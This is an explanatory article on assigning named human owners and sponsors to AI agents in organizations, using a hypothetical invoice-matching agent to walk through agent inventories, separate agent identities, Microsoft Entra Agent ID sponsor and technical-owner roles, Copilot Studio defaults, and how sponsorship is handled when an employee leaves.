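# Named human owners and sponsors for AI agents in organizations

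## What it means to name an owner for an AI agent

A named owner of an AI agent is a person whom an organization designates to answer for that agent. An agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems over several steps, with some freedom to choose them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the software plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Unlike a script that copies files every night exactly as written, an agent may reach the same goal by a different route each time. It may also still be running long after the person who set it up has moved to other work.

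Organizations that deploy agents increasingly keep an agent inventory (also called a register or registry), a central record of each agent's purpose, access and named owner. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists, who almost all agreed that such a record has to come first. The sample is small, and both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. Still, it is hard to dispute the interviewees' reason, that nobody can govern agents without knowing which ones exist and who owns them.

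### One agent and the people around it

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a manufacturer receives a few thousand supplier invoices a month. Each night an agent reads the new ones, compares them with the purchase orders and delivery records, marks those that match as ready for payment, and emails the supplier when the figures disagree. The accounting system then automatically pays ready invoices of up to $10,000, and a payments clerk releases the larger ones by hand.

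Several people are involved with this agent. Joan Pettifer, the head of accounts payable, decided to have it built because matching took up half of her team's time. A developer at an outside consultancy wrote its instructions and connected it to the accounting system. An IT systems administrator now maintains its configuration and can switch it off. The clerk approves some of its results, and the treasury team uses all of them to plan the company's cash.

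Suppose the agent marks a forged invoice for $80,000 as ready, the clerk releases it, and the money is gone. Any of four people might be asked to explain: the developer who wrote the matching rule, the administrator who gave the agent its access, the clerk who released the invoice, or Pettifer, who wanted the agent. Naming an owner means deciding beforehand who has to account for the agent as a whole, and here the natural choice is Pettifer.

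The developer who built the agent probably understands it best but is a poor candidate for owner, because the consultancy's involvement ends with its contract. The administrator can stop the agent within a minute but has no particular view on whether its emails are harming relations with suppliers, or whether the company still needs it. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, therefore lists a business owner and a technical owner separately in its minimal set of controls. The terms for these roles are not standardized. In Microsoft Entra, an identity system, a "sponsor" answers for an agent, and "owner" refers to the technical role. Australian government policy has an "accountable use case owner", who answers for one use of AI, which may involve several agents.

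The clerk is responsible only for releasing one invoice on one afternoon. If the agent began to accept small invoices that had no delivery record, her approvals would not catch the problem, because the accounting system pays small invoices without her approval.

Naming an owner for an agent is separate from assigning legal liability. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that an agent has no legal personhood and finds that no jurisdiction has yet established a liability framework for autonomous agents. A supplier with a grievance would ordinarily pursue the company, and naming an owner in an internal inventory does not obviously change that. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a public register that ties each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define the agent's authority. A legal person can be a company, however, so the register could be complete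 without naming any employee.

One person often fills most of these roles. Low-code tools let an employee with no technical training build an agent in an afternoon, and that employee is then its builder, administrator, approver and user. The distinctions between the roles start to matter when the employee changes jobs or cannot explain something the agent did.

### Identities, credentials and permissions

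An owner's name in an inventory is of little use after an incident unless someone can trace the agent's action to that name through the company's identity system. An identity is the entry that computer systems use to tell one user or program from another. A credential, such as a password, a certificate or an API key, proves that identity. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines an API key as a static credential that authenticates software to an external service. A permission is something the identity may do, such as reading a mailbox or changing the status of an invoice. A non-human identity is an account or credential used by software rather than a person.

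The invoice agent could run under its own identity. The log would then show that "invoice-agent-01" changed the status of invoice 4471 at 2:14 a.m. That entry wouldn't name a person, but anyone could look up the agent in the inventory and find Pettifer, as long as the inventory was accurate. The administrator could also keep the agent's permissions narrow and cut off its access without affecting anyone else.

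An AI agent could instead use a shared account. Companies have long created accounts for programs, called service accounts, and let several programs use the same one. If the agent signed in as "finance-service", the log would show only that name, and the action could have come from the agent, a backup script, a reporting tool or any employee who knows the password. An investigator could not confidently trace the action to the agent, let alone to its owner. Organizations should weigh this lack of accountability before they permit shared accounts, according to *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

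The agent could also run under Pettifer's own account. Her name would then be on every line of the log, but the log wouldn't show whether she or the agent had acted. She might be blamed for a change she never saw, or deny one she made. The agent would also have all her permissions, including ones it doesn't need, such as the access she probably has to directors' pay. Elsayed and Jones report that agents in large companies usually do run with their creator's access. One of their interviewees, who works in healthcare, described how an employee who is allowed to see patient records builds an agent and shares it with colleagues, who can then reach those records through the agent without having clearance themselves.

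*The Integrator Advantage* advises companies against running agents on shared service accounts or permanently under a human's identity. Many organizations appear not to follow this advice. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

In a combined arrangement, the agent has its own identity and carries a grant that traces back to the person for whom it is acting. The log can then record both, for example as "invoice-agent-01, on behalf of the clerk". In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose to explore links from agents to specific users and from actions to the agent's own identity. NIST is still some way from issuing guidance. Its center responsible for the project,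 the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments it received and continues to invite more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Authority is hard to trace when one agent passes work to a second and the second to a third. Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard for checking the authority in such a chain back to its human source.

Even a perfect grant of authority would not identify the agent's owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates delegation, which gives an agent the right to act for a limited time, from ownership, which binds it to the human responsible for it. The clerk may lend the agent her authority for one task, but Pettifer, as its owner, is still responsible for it after that authority ends.

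### Where the practice comes from

Before AI agents, security teams learned to name someone responsible for service accounts, which tend to outlive the projects that needed them. Under NIST's catalogue of controls, organizations assign account managers, tell them when a user leaves or transfers, and disable accounts that no longer belong to any user or individual. A related control on hardware and software inventories calls for a way to identify, by name, position or role, the individuals accountable for administering each component. NIST's reasoning is that somebody should be looking after the component, and others need to reach that person if it turns out to be the source of a breach or has to be replaced.

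The rules have generally been looser for software than for people. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that publishes a widely used set of safeguards, asks organizations to list each person's name in their inventory of accounts. For service accounts, it asks only for a department, a purpose and a review date, and for a check at least every quarter. The completeness score depends on whether the fields are filled in, so an entry that lists a dissolved department would count as complete. CIS also notes that teams often share service accounts and that some are discovered only in an audit.

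Microsoft's *Govern on-premises service accounts* defines the owner as the user or group accountable for the account, and allows this to be a business owner, a member of the IT team or an infrastructure owner. This flexibility is mostly harmless for a conventional program, because its behavior is fixed and an engineer who knows the code can answer for it. It works less well for an agent. If an invoice agent disputes a delivery charge with a supplier of twenty years, whether it was right to do so is a business question that an engineer may not be able to answer. This seems to be the best argument for naming a business manager as the owner, a role usually given to IT staff.

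### An entry for the invoice agent

No agreed standard exists for what an inventory entry must contain, but the proposals overlap a good deal. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask for a named owner, a one-line purpose that the owner writes, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date. Guidance on service accounts adds links to the connected systems, a risk assessment and, in Microsoft's *Govern service accounts*, a review period. A minimal entry might combine all of these.

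| Field | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Identity | invoice-agent-01, an account that nothing else uses |
| Named owner | Joan Pettifer, head of accounts payable |
| Technical administrator | The systems administrator for finance, IT department |
| Purpose | "Match supplier invoices to orders and deliveries, so that we pay the right amount on time" |
| Permissions | Read the invoice mailbox, purchase orders and delivery records; mark invoices as ready for payment; email suppliers already on file |
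| Connected systems | Accounting system, mail server |
| Human approval | Payments clerk releases invoices above $10,000 |
| Risk | High: a false match sends money to the wrong party |
| Review | Every quarter, by the named owner |
| Expiry | June 30, 2027, unless the owner renews |

The purpose line is probably more than a formality. Rosenbacke and colleagues remark that an agent stores the instruction it received but not the purpose behind it. Without the purpose line, Pettifer's successor could read every instruction and still not know what the agent was for, or whether the need had passed. People can also check the agent's permissions against the line, which gives no reason for access to payroll.

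Access reviews and expiry dates both guard against neglect. In an access review, someone periodically confirms or withdraws an account's permissions, but a distracted owner can confirm them without looking. An expiry date stops the agent unless somebody acts. Without either, an entry can easily outlast Pettifer's employment and leave an orphaned agent, one that still runs or holds access although no current employee answers for it.

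Sources disagree on whether the owner field should hold a person at all. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about consequential decisions in general, insist on an identifiable person and rule out a committee, a function or a title. NIST accepts a position or role, and Microsoft's service-account guidance accepts a group. A job title stays valid after a resignation, unlike a name, but when a message goes to a group, each member may assume that another will deal with it. Recording both the name and the post, as in the table, takes little effort, although it leaves open what happens while the post is vacant.

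### What a name might do

At a minimum, naming an owner lets other people know whom to contact. Suppose a supplier complains late on a Friday about four hundred identical emails, and the engineer on duty wants to know whether stopping the agent will delay Monday's payments. Pettifer, the named owner, can tell him even if she has not thought about the agent since spring, provided that the entry is current and she answers the phone.

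Being named might also give the owner a reason to take care. If Pettifer expects to explain the agent's mistakes, she may check a sample of its matches, turn down permissions it doesn't need, and retire it when it stops being useful. For that to happen, she has to know that she is the owner, have the time and authority to act, and believe that someone will ask for an explanation. An inventory cannot supply these conditions. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, the duty to explain, from accountability, where the explanation can lead to correction or sanction. They call the name "decoration" if the record can change nothing.

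Finally, naming an owner determines who takes the blame. If Pettifer ignored three warnings about forged invoices, the loss is partly her fault. But if the consultancy's matching rule was faulty, or IT refused her request for tighter controls, the company can still blame her as the named owner and use that as an excuse not to investigate further. Rosenbacke and colleagues want names on record so that responsibility for decisions isn't lost in committees, and they want reviewers to judge a decision by what people knew at the time instead of by how it turned out. They also warn about surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing sicker patients. A manager who expects blame regardless of what she does has a similar incentive to refuse ownership of any agent that does difficult work.

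An inventory might work very well for finding an agent's owner without influencing how carefully anyone supervises the agent, so proof that it helps people find owners doesn't show that it improves supervision.

Three questions about the practice remain. The first is whether naming a person changes how anyone behaves. Most of the evidence on this comes from auditing, banking and the psychology of accountability, and applying it to AI agents takes an extra step of argument. The second is what happens when the named person leaves. The third is whether the arrangement still works when agents far outnumber the people who can watch them. Pettifer answers for one agent, and she understands the job it does. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human one, though that category is much broader than AI agents.

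## Microsoft Entra Agent ID: a required sponsor for each agent

Entra Agent ID is the part of Microsoft's identity system, Entra, that gives AI agents their own accounts. Entra does not create an agent's identity unless the request names a sponsor, the person or group responsible for the agent's purpose, access and continued existence. In an ordinary inventory, by contrast, the owner field can stay empty for months while the agent runs.

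Microsoft revised the rules several times in 2026 as the product moved from preview to general release, so guides from earlier in the year are unreliable on some points.

### Blueprints, identities and user accounts

Entra already had an account type for software, called a service principal. Microsoft says it added agent identities because service principals suit programs that a company builds once and maintains for years, with a known owner, whereas an agent may exist for a few minutes, and an automated workflow may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. An agent identity is technically a service principal, but of a special type that administrators can find and restrict separately.

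Each agent identity comes from a blueprint, a reusable template for one kind of agent. In Microsoft's example, a company deploys a sales assistant separately for North America, South America, large customers and startups, and each copy gets its own agent identity. The blueprint records the assistant's name, its publisher and the permissions that all copies share, such as reading a user's calendar. If the assistant has a fault, an administrator can disable all the copies in one step or withdraw a single permission from all of them.

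The blueprint also holds the credentials, because an agent identity has no password or key of its own. When the invoice agent starts its nightly run, the software authenticates with the blueprint's credentials, and Entra issues a token, a short-lived electronic pass, in the name of invoice-agent-01. The accounting system accepts the token and can log the action under that agent's name. An individual agent therefore has no key to steal, but a thief with the blueprint's credentials could presumably act as any agent made from it.

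Some systems accept only user accounts. For these, Entra can pair an agent identity with a second account that looks like an employee's but is labeled as an agent's. Microsoft gives the example of a Copilot Studio agent that needs data from Dataverse, Microsoft's business database. Someone has to create the user account so that an administrator can assign it the right security roles. The pairing is always one to one. According to Microsoft, if someone deletes the agent identity, the user account stays in the directory, unable to sign in, until someone removes it by hand.

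### Technical owner, sponsor and manager

A person can be an agent's technical owner, sponsor or manager. The technical owner handles configuration and credentials and is usually a developer or an IT specialist. The sponsor is normally someone from the business side who knows what the agent is for. The manager role gives the agent a place in the organization chart, and Microsoft lists it only for the agent's user account. For the invoice agent, Joan Pettifer would be the sponsor, and the systems administrator for finance would be the technical owner. If the agent had a user account, its manager might be Pettifer or one of her team leaders.

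| | Technical owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the role | Users, including guests, and service principals; no groups | Users, including guests, and some types of group | Individual users |
| Required | No | Yes, when someone creates a blueprint or agent identity | No |
| Change settings and credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Request access for the agent | Not through this role | Yes | Yes, for the agent's user account |
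| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable the agent | Yes | No | No |
| Soft-delete the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restore it or delete it permanently | Yes | No | No |
| Change the sponsors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the technical owners | Yes | No | No |

A service principal, which is a software identity, can be a technical owner but not a sponsor. Microsoft intends software ownership for services that manage other agents without human intervention.

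A sponsor can disable an agent with a few clicks in a self-service portal. This blocks people from using the agent and stops Entra from issuing tokens to it. Soft deletion moves the agent to a recycle bin, where Entra normally keeps items for 30 days. The sponsor can't undo either step. Microsoft's page on these roles used to list "enabling" agents among the sponsor's powers, but the September 2026 change to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers*, a tracked copy of that page, removed the word. A sponsor who disables or deletes an agent by mistake now has to ask a technical owner or an administrator to recover it. The instructions for sponsors, tracked in *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), gained the same warning on September 4.

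The sponsor also has some influence over the agent's access. Entra can bundle permissions into an access package, which grants them through an approval process for a limited time. When a package is about to expire, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can either request an extension, which must go through approval again, or let the access lapse. Pettifer could not remove the invoice agent's permission to email suppliers, but if the permission came in a package, she could decline to renew it. The agent can also gain access without a request from her, since Microsoft says an administrator can assign a package directly and an agent can request one programmatically.

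A sponsor has a weaker role on the agent's optional user account. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), as revised in July 2026, explains that this account's sponsor field was intended mainly for the sponsors of outside guests. The field is optional and holds at most five names, and the people listed cannot change or disable the account. Microsoft recommends treating the agent identity's sponsor as primarily responsible. This is sensible because an investigator who looked only at the user account might find a different name or none.

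### How a name gets into the field

When a person creates an agent identity through an application, Entra makes that person the sponsor unless the request specifies someone else. Entra never automatically makes people with Agent ID administrator roles sponsors, because Microsoft does not want to burden them with direct responsibility for individual agents. An administrator who sets up agents for other departments presumably has to find a sponsor in each one.

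Software can also create agents with no person involved in the request, which Microsoft calls an app-only request. The creating service must then name at least one user or supported group as sponsor. A developer might meet the requirement by writing one name into the code. Suppose a support platform creates an agent for every customer complaint and deletes it when the complaint is closed. The head of customer support could be the sponsor of every one, including many deleted before she could have opened the portal. It would make more sense for her to answer for the blueprint, which also needs its own sponsor. Microsoft limits platforms from other companies to 250 agent identities per blueprint when they use app-only requests, but the limit doesn't apply to its own Copilot Studio and Foundry.

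The published rules for creation include no step at which the sponsor agrees to the role. Because the sponsor field has a default, every agent in a company can have a sponsor without anyone having chosen one. Microsoft's planning guide *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* rates the effort of assigning sponsors as "medium" because a company has to identify the right person for each agent, potentially across many teams. The guide also warns that an agent without a sponsor effectively operates without oversight, but having a sponsor who has never looked at the agent isn't much better.

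*Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the product's documentation, describes newer lifecycle policies, still in preview, that address part of this problem. Administrators can use them to require a minimum number of sponsors and make sponsors reconfirm their role periodically. Reconfirmation at least prompts sponsors to say whether they still sponsor the agent, though it has the same weakness as an access review.

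### A Copilot Studio agent from draft to publication

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool for building agents, fills in the sponsor field so the maker doesn't have to. The feature was at first a setting that administrators turned on for one environment, or workspace, at a time, according to Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents (preview)*. Microsoft says new agents began getting identities automatically on March 18, 2026, though companies could still opt out. Simform, a consultancy that builds agents on Microsoft's cloud, reports that the opt-out for environments ended in July.

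Suppose Daniel Roth, an analyst in Pettifer's department, wants an agent that tells the company's buyers when a supplier will be paid. He starts a draft in Copilot Studio, which creates an agent identity from a blueprint that Microsoft owns and records him as the sponsor. At this point nobody has reviewed the idea, and the agent can't do anything useful.

If Roth abandons the draft, it keeps its identity, with his name attached, until somebody deletes the agent. Simform points out that no role has that job by default. Every identity, including an abandoned draft's, counts toward the directory's limit, which is 50,000 objects by default and 300,000 for most companies that have verified their internet domain. At the limit, Copilot Studio can't create new agents. Administrators can turn on a preview policy that sends a notice after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 days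 and deletes it after 455.

If Roth continues, he connects the agent to a SharePoint site that holds the payment calendar and, through a custom connector written by a colleague, to the accounting system. The agent's identity gets its permissions only when he publishes the agent. As Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains, adding a whole connector lets the agent perform every operation the connector offers, while adding individual actions permits only those actions. Custom connectors add no permissions to the identity, so an administrator who checked Roth's agent in Entra would see the link to SharePoint but miss the more sensitive link to the accounting system.

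Publishing the agent changes what it can do and who relies on it, but Roth is still its sponsor. Microsoft says that creators often sponsor unpublished agents, while sponsors of published agents typically come from the teams that use them. Someone has to reassign the sponsorship, though, and Simform found no documented setting that lets a company choose a different default sponsor for Copilot Studio.

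The creator seems to be the right default sponsor for a draft. Nobody else knows that the agent exists, and only Roth can say whether he still wants it. The alternatives are worse because Pettifer would have to sponsor every experiment in her department, and a central administrator would have to sponsor thousands.

The default is harder to defend once forty buyers depend on the agent. Roth still understands it best, but he may have no authority to decide that buyers should see payment dates, or to refuse when the purchasing department asks to give the agent access to bank details. He may also not realize that building a small tool made him accountable for it. A company could keep the creator as sponsor of drafts and require someone to confirm or replace the sponsor before publication. Microsoft recommends something similar when a company rebuilds an agent in Copilot Studio. Whoever rebuilds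 the agent becomes its owner by default, even if they are an IT specialist who has never used it, and Microsoft tells them to review who the owner and sponsor should be.

### Groups and the limit of 100 sponsors

An agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, at most five of which can be groups. Every member of a sponsoring group has the sponsor's rights, so if the groups are large, more than 100 people may be able to disable the same agent.

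Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) limits new group sponsors to Microsoft 365 groups, which support shared mailboxes and Teams channels, and dynamic groups, whose membership follows a rule such as "everyone in accounts payable with the title of team leader". Existing group sponsors of other types continue to work. Microsoft made the change so that administrators and automated tools can quickly find out who is responsible for an agent, or which agents a given person is responsible for.

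Using a group as the sponsor helps maintain continuity when people leave. If Pettifer alone sponsors the invoice agent and resigns, someone has to replace her, or Entra has to transfer the sponsorship to her manager. With a dynamic group for the heads of accounts payable, her successor becomes a sponsor once the personnel record is updated and Entra processes the change. According to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, the new member's rights may take up to 24 hours to work. A group also helps when one member is ill, because another can stop the agent.

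However, no particular person answers for an agent that belongs to a group. If Entra lists the "AP-leads" group as responsible, the engineer on duty has several people to call but cannot tell which of them knows the agent. Notices about expiring access, like any message to a group, may go unanswered, although experiments would be needed to show whether people take less care when they share responsibility. One team leader might also disable the invoice agent over a complaint while another needs it for the month-end payments, and neither could turn it back on.

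Entra allows a company to name Pettifer as a sponsor and add a group as her backup, which seems better than using either alone. Entra has no separate role for a lead sponsor, so the company would have to record elsewhere that people should call her first. The limit of 100 sponsors is probably harmless technically, but having more than three or four is difficult to justify as a way of assigning responsibility.

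### Agents outside the requirement

Entra can require a sponsor only for agents that request an agent identity. Within Microsoft's own products, the largest group of exceptions has been older Copilot Studio agents, which run on ordinary app registrations, Entra's earlier way of registering software. These include agents built before March 18, 2026 and agents from companies that had opted out. Copilot Studio added each agent's owner to the registration, so these agents weren't necessarily anonymous, but Entra treated them as standard applications, not agents. Microsoft also acknowledges that some existing agents "might not have sponsors yet".

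These agents were hard to migrate at first. Microsoft's instructions from the first half of 2026 described rebuilding each one by hand as a new agent, reconnecting its data sources, and running it for 10 to 14 days before retiring the original. Microsoft advised companies to wait for an automated method for agents in heavy daily use, so the agents people relied on most were the last to get sponsors. That advice is now out of date, because Microsoft began offering self-service migration on August 24, 2026, and started migrating the remaining agents automatically in September.

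Agents built in Agent Builder, the simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, have no Agent ID, so the sponsor requirement doesn't apply to them, even if an employee shares one with a department. Whether the company has a sponsor on record therefore depends on the tool, which the employee may have chosen for convenience.

The sponsor requirement also does not cover every agent from outside Microsoft. *Service Dependencies* (2026), another record of documentation changes, names AWS Bedrock and n8n as platforms whose agents can use Entra, but a developer has to build the connection. A developer can instead give an agent an ordinary service principal or let it run under an employee's account, and Entra would then not require a sponsor. Microsoft cautions that a company that blocks agent identities altogether may push its teams toward "less transparent" types of identity. The sponsor requirement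 could have the same effect on a smaller scale if developers came to see it as an obstacle, although so far they have to do very little to meet it.

A company looking for its unsponsored agents may have to check more than one place. According to Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*, Microsoft moved its agent inventory from Entra to a separate product, Agent 365, in May 2026, but kept the agents' identities in Entra. An agent listed in the inventory may therefore not have a sponsor.

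### Answering for something one cannot configure

It may seem unfair to hold a sponsor accountable for software whose settings she can't change. If the invoice agent starts sending one supplier four reminders a night, Pettifer, its sponsor, can shut it down but can't correct the instruction that causes the problem.

Microsoft says that it separated the two roles to keep both operational control and oversight "without excessive permissions". This is persuasive on security grounds. The head of accounts payable doesn't need to handle credentials, and an attacker who took over her account could stop the agent or request more access for it, but couldn't sign in as the agent. In Copilot Studio's earlier design, by contrast, the agent's owner was also an owner of the app registration and could create new credentials for it. The danger was limited because Copilot Studio gave those registrations no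 permissions and their tokens couldn't reach customer data. With Agent ID, nobody in the company, including its administrators, can generate a token for a Copilot Studio agent.

The separation also requires anyone who wants the agent to have more access to give someone else a reason. If Pettifer could widen the invoice agent's permissions herself, she could give it access to the payroll system without anyone asking why it needed it.

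The objection is also weaker if the sponsor answers only for the duties Microsoft assigns to the role. Pettifer doesn't need to know how to configure the agent to judge whether the company still needs it and whether its access fits its purpose. The technical owner is responsible for a faulty matching rule. But nothing in Entra ensures that Pettifer's employer would respect that distinction after losing $80,000.

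Sponsors are still in a difficult position in three situations. The first is a security incident, when Microsoft expects the sponsor to help decide whether the agent's behavior is normal. Pettifer would immediately recognize an odd email to a supplier of twenty years. But Entra's automatic detection looks for signs like sudden increases in sign-ins, failed access attempts and contact with unfamiliar systems, and with that evidence she probably couldn't tell an attack from a software update.

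The second is the decision to stop the agent. The sponsor can't restart it alone, which makes sense after a real break-in, since Microsoft's procedure calls for new credentials first and she can't issue them. But she still has to wait for someone else after a false alarm, while invoices pile up. A sponsor who knows this might hesitate to disable an agent on suspicion alone, when stopping it early would be most useful.

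The third is that an agent may have no technical owner, since Entra makes that role optional. Pettifer can be an agent's sponsor with nobody assigned to carry out her requests. She could still go to an administrator, but the administrator might never have heard of the agent and would have to work out how it was built before changing anything. This seems a more serious flaw than separating the roles, which works only if the sponsor has someone technical to ask.

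Makers like Roth who sponsor their own agents hardly face the problem, because they can edit the instructions in Copilot Studio. It arises when a company follows Microsoft's advice and replaces the maker as sponsor with someone from the business. Pettifer has more authority than Roth to decide what the agent should do, but being its sponsor doesn't enable her to change it. A company could deal with most of this by making its own rule that every agent must have a named technical owner as well as a sponsor before it goes into use.

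## When the owner leaves the organization

When an employee leaves, most companies collect her laptop and badge and close her accounts. This routine can easily miss an agent she built, because the agent has its own identity and keeps working after the company closes her account. If nobody takes over the agent, it becomes orphaned. In Microsoft Entra, what happens to the agent depends largely on settings that somebody has to configure before she leaves.

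Simform gives the example of a finance manager who builds a reconciliation agent in March and leaves in September. Suppose she is Carol Whitby, a colleague of Joan Pettifer's. Every night her agent compares the company's bank statements with its ledger and posts small corrections, such as missing bank charges, without human approval. Copilot Studio recorded her as the sponsor when she built it, and she never changed the default. She gives notice in August, and her last day is September 30.

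### The resignation with a leaver workflow

Entra's Lifecycle Workflows feature runs a list of tasks when an employee joins, changes jobs or leaves. An administrator creates each workflow from a template and chooses what triggers it, which employees it covers and which tasks it includes. Three of the tasks concern agents' sponsors, and Microsoft offers them only in workflows for people who move or leave:

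- "Send email to manager about sponsorship changes" informs the manager that the employee sponsored one or more agents.
- "Send email to co-sponsors about sponsor changes" informs anyone who shared the role.
- "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager" changes the sponsor field itself.

Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* describes a transfer task that looks up the employee's manager, finds every agent identity the employee sponsors, and replaces the employee with the manager as a sponsor of each.

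Suppose the company's leaver workflow includes all three. On September 30 it also disables Whitby's account, cancels the tokens that keep her signed in to applications and removes her licenses. The agent signs in with its blueprint's credentials and doesn't need any of these, so it reconciles the bank statements that night as usual. The sponsor field now lists her manager, the finance director, who has received an email about the change.

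This is about the best result Entra offers, but the director would probably still have to look up the agents himself. Microsoft's sample email mentions that the employee has moved and that he has taken over their sponsorships, but it doesn't list the agents. An administrator can customize the text, although Microsoft's examples of details that Entra can fill in all concern the employee or the manager. Even after looking up the agents, the director wouldn't know why Whitby let this agent post corrections of only up to $50. Only she can explain that, preferably in September. Lifecycle Workflows can email a manager before an employee's last day, which would be a good time to schedule that conversation.

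The workflow also has no built-in task that transfers the role of technical owner, which Whitby may have held too. Microsoft's description of the transfer task mentions agent identities but not blueprints, which have their own sponsors, so an administrator should check whether blueprint sponsorships also pass to the manager.

### The resignation without a workflow or a manager

Suppose nobody built a leaver workflow, and an administrator disables Whitby's account by hand. According to Simform, Entra doesn't automatically check whether a sponsor's account is still active, so the agent keeps running with a former employee listed as its sponsor.

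A workflow doesn't help if Whitby has no manager on record. In Simform's version, her department head left in June and the manager field in her account stayed blank. The transfer task needs that field, and Simform found no documented fallback for when it is empty. A setting on each task determines whether the workflow continues after an error. If it continues, it may delete Whitby's account even though nobody has taken over her agents. If it stops, later offboarding steps may not happen, which could leave some of her access open, but somebody is more likely to investigate.

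On October 1 nothing looks wrong. If the agent had run under Whitby's own account, it would have stopped when the administrator disabled that account. Someone in finance would have complained the next morning, and the company would have discovered that it depended on the agent. Separate identities for agents improve security and make actions easier to trace, but they also mean that an owner's resignation no longer interrupts the agent or draws attention to it.

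Problems may appear weeks after the sponsor leaves. In November the bank changes how it labels its charges, and the agent starts posting them to the wrong account. An accountant notices and calls the sponsor's number, which now belongs to someone in marketing. An administrator can disable the agent but doesn't know whether the month-end close depends on it. A routine search for agents without a sponsor would have missed this one, because its sponsor field still lists the former employee.

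An administrator shutting down an orphaned agent may start by disabling its paired user account, if it has one. If only that account is disabled, the agent loses its mailbox and its presence in Teams, but Entra can still issue tokens to its identity, and it can still act through application permissions. Rencore, which sells governance software, has a check for agents in this "half-decommissioned" state.

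### Whether the transfer is automatic

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens without a workflow. The governance overview and *Manage agent identities in your organization* describe the transfer to the manager as automatic. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* goes further and describes what happens in a company that has no workflows. The task documentation, however, treats the transfer as something an administrator adds. Microsoft's list of new features and its blog post about the public preview also mention the transfer.

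| Page | What happens when a sponsor leaves | What the company has to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's governance overview | Sponsorship passes to the manager automatically | Nothing for the transfer; workflows "can help streamline" the process |
| Microsoft's management guide | Entra reassigns sponsorship to the manager automatically | Nothing for the transfer; two email tasks are available |
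| Microsoft's workflow planning guide | Sponsorship passes to the manager automatically, but nobody hears about it | A workflow, to notify people |
| Microsoft's task documentation | Sponsorship passes to the manager when the transfer task runs | A workflow with that task, and a manager on record |
| Microsoft's list of new features | Workflow templates notify people and transfer sponsorship automatically | Presumably a workflow made from a template |
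| Microsoft's blog post | Workflows notify the company, which can then reassign the agent | A workflow, and someone to choose a new sponsor |

"Automatic" could mean that the workflow makes the change without anyone editing the field by hand. That reading would fit the list of new features and perhaps the overview, but not the workflow planning guide, where Microsoft warns that agents "silently transfer" in companies without workflows. Alternatively, the pages may describe different stages of the product. The management guide lists the two email tasks but not the transfer task, so it may be older than that task.

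Microsoft's pages describe a transfer task that an administrator has to add to a workflow and that needs a manager on record. They don't establish that Entra transfers sponsorship without this task. Microsoft doesn't specify whether a disabled account, a deleted account or a date in the personnel record would trigger a built-in transfer, or what Entra would do if there were no manager. *Control 2.26*, a guide to governing agents in Entra, treats the built-in transfer as a default, but it may be following Microsoft's wording. Simform concludes that sponsorship moves only through the task. This seems more likely, because Microsoft would have had little reason to offer the task for leavers if Entra already did the same for everyone.

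A company can test whether sponsorship transfers when an employee leaves. An administrator creates a test employee with a manager, makes the employee the sponsor of a harmless agent, disables the employee's account, deletes it a week later, and checks the sponsor field after each step. Until the company has run this test, it is safer to assume that nothing will transfer.

If the silent transfer does exist, it would help only slightly. An engineer could find a current employee to call, but the finance director would be the sponsor of Whitby's agent on paper without knowing it, and would have no reason to look at the agent before the call. Microsoft calls this "orphaned accountability".

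### How agents pile up on managers

Even when agents pass to the leaver's manager as designed, each resignation gives the manager more agents to oversee. Suppose a finance director has ten people reporting to him, two of them leave each year, and each leaver sponsors 30 agents. He inherits 60 agents a year. If he doesn't retire or reassign any, he has 180 after three years, and he may never have seen most of them at work.

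A quarterly review that took 15 minutes per agent would take him 45 hours, more than a full working week. If he could spare only three hours, he'd have one minute per agent, enough to read its name and click "confirm".

Agents also accumulate higher up the organization as managers leave. When the director leaves, his manager inherits all 180 agents at once, plus any he built himself. If she has already inherited as many from another department, she now sponsors at least 360 agents, and reviewing them properly would take 90 hours a quarter. With each transfer, the new sponsor is also less likely to know what the agents were for.

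Thirty agents per leaver is high for many companies today, since Simform writes for mid-sized companies that may have only a few dozen agents in total. But abandoned drafts also count, and one person who automates a department's work can easily reach 30. If each leaver had five agents, the director would inherit only ten a year, which he could probably manage.

Transfers between departments can add to the problem. The same task can be used when employees change jobs, and it passes on everything they sponsor even if they still work nearby and could answer questions. It looks up the manager when it runs, so if the personnel record already shows the new manager, the old department's agents would presumably go to someone who has never worked with that department.

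It would be better for Whitby to go through her agents with the director before her last day, delete the drafts and assign each of the others to someone who uses it. The reconciliation agent might go to the accountant who reads its reports every morning. Entra can't make that choice because it has data only on who her manager is, although some software companies infer a suitable successor from records of who has worked on what.

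### Co-sponsors and groups

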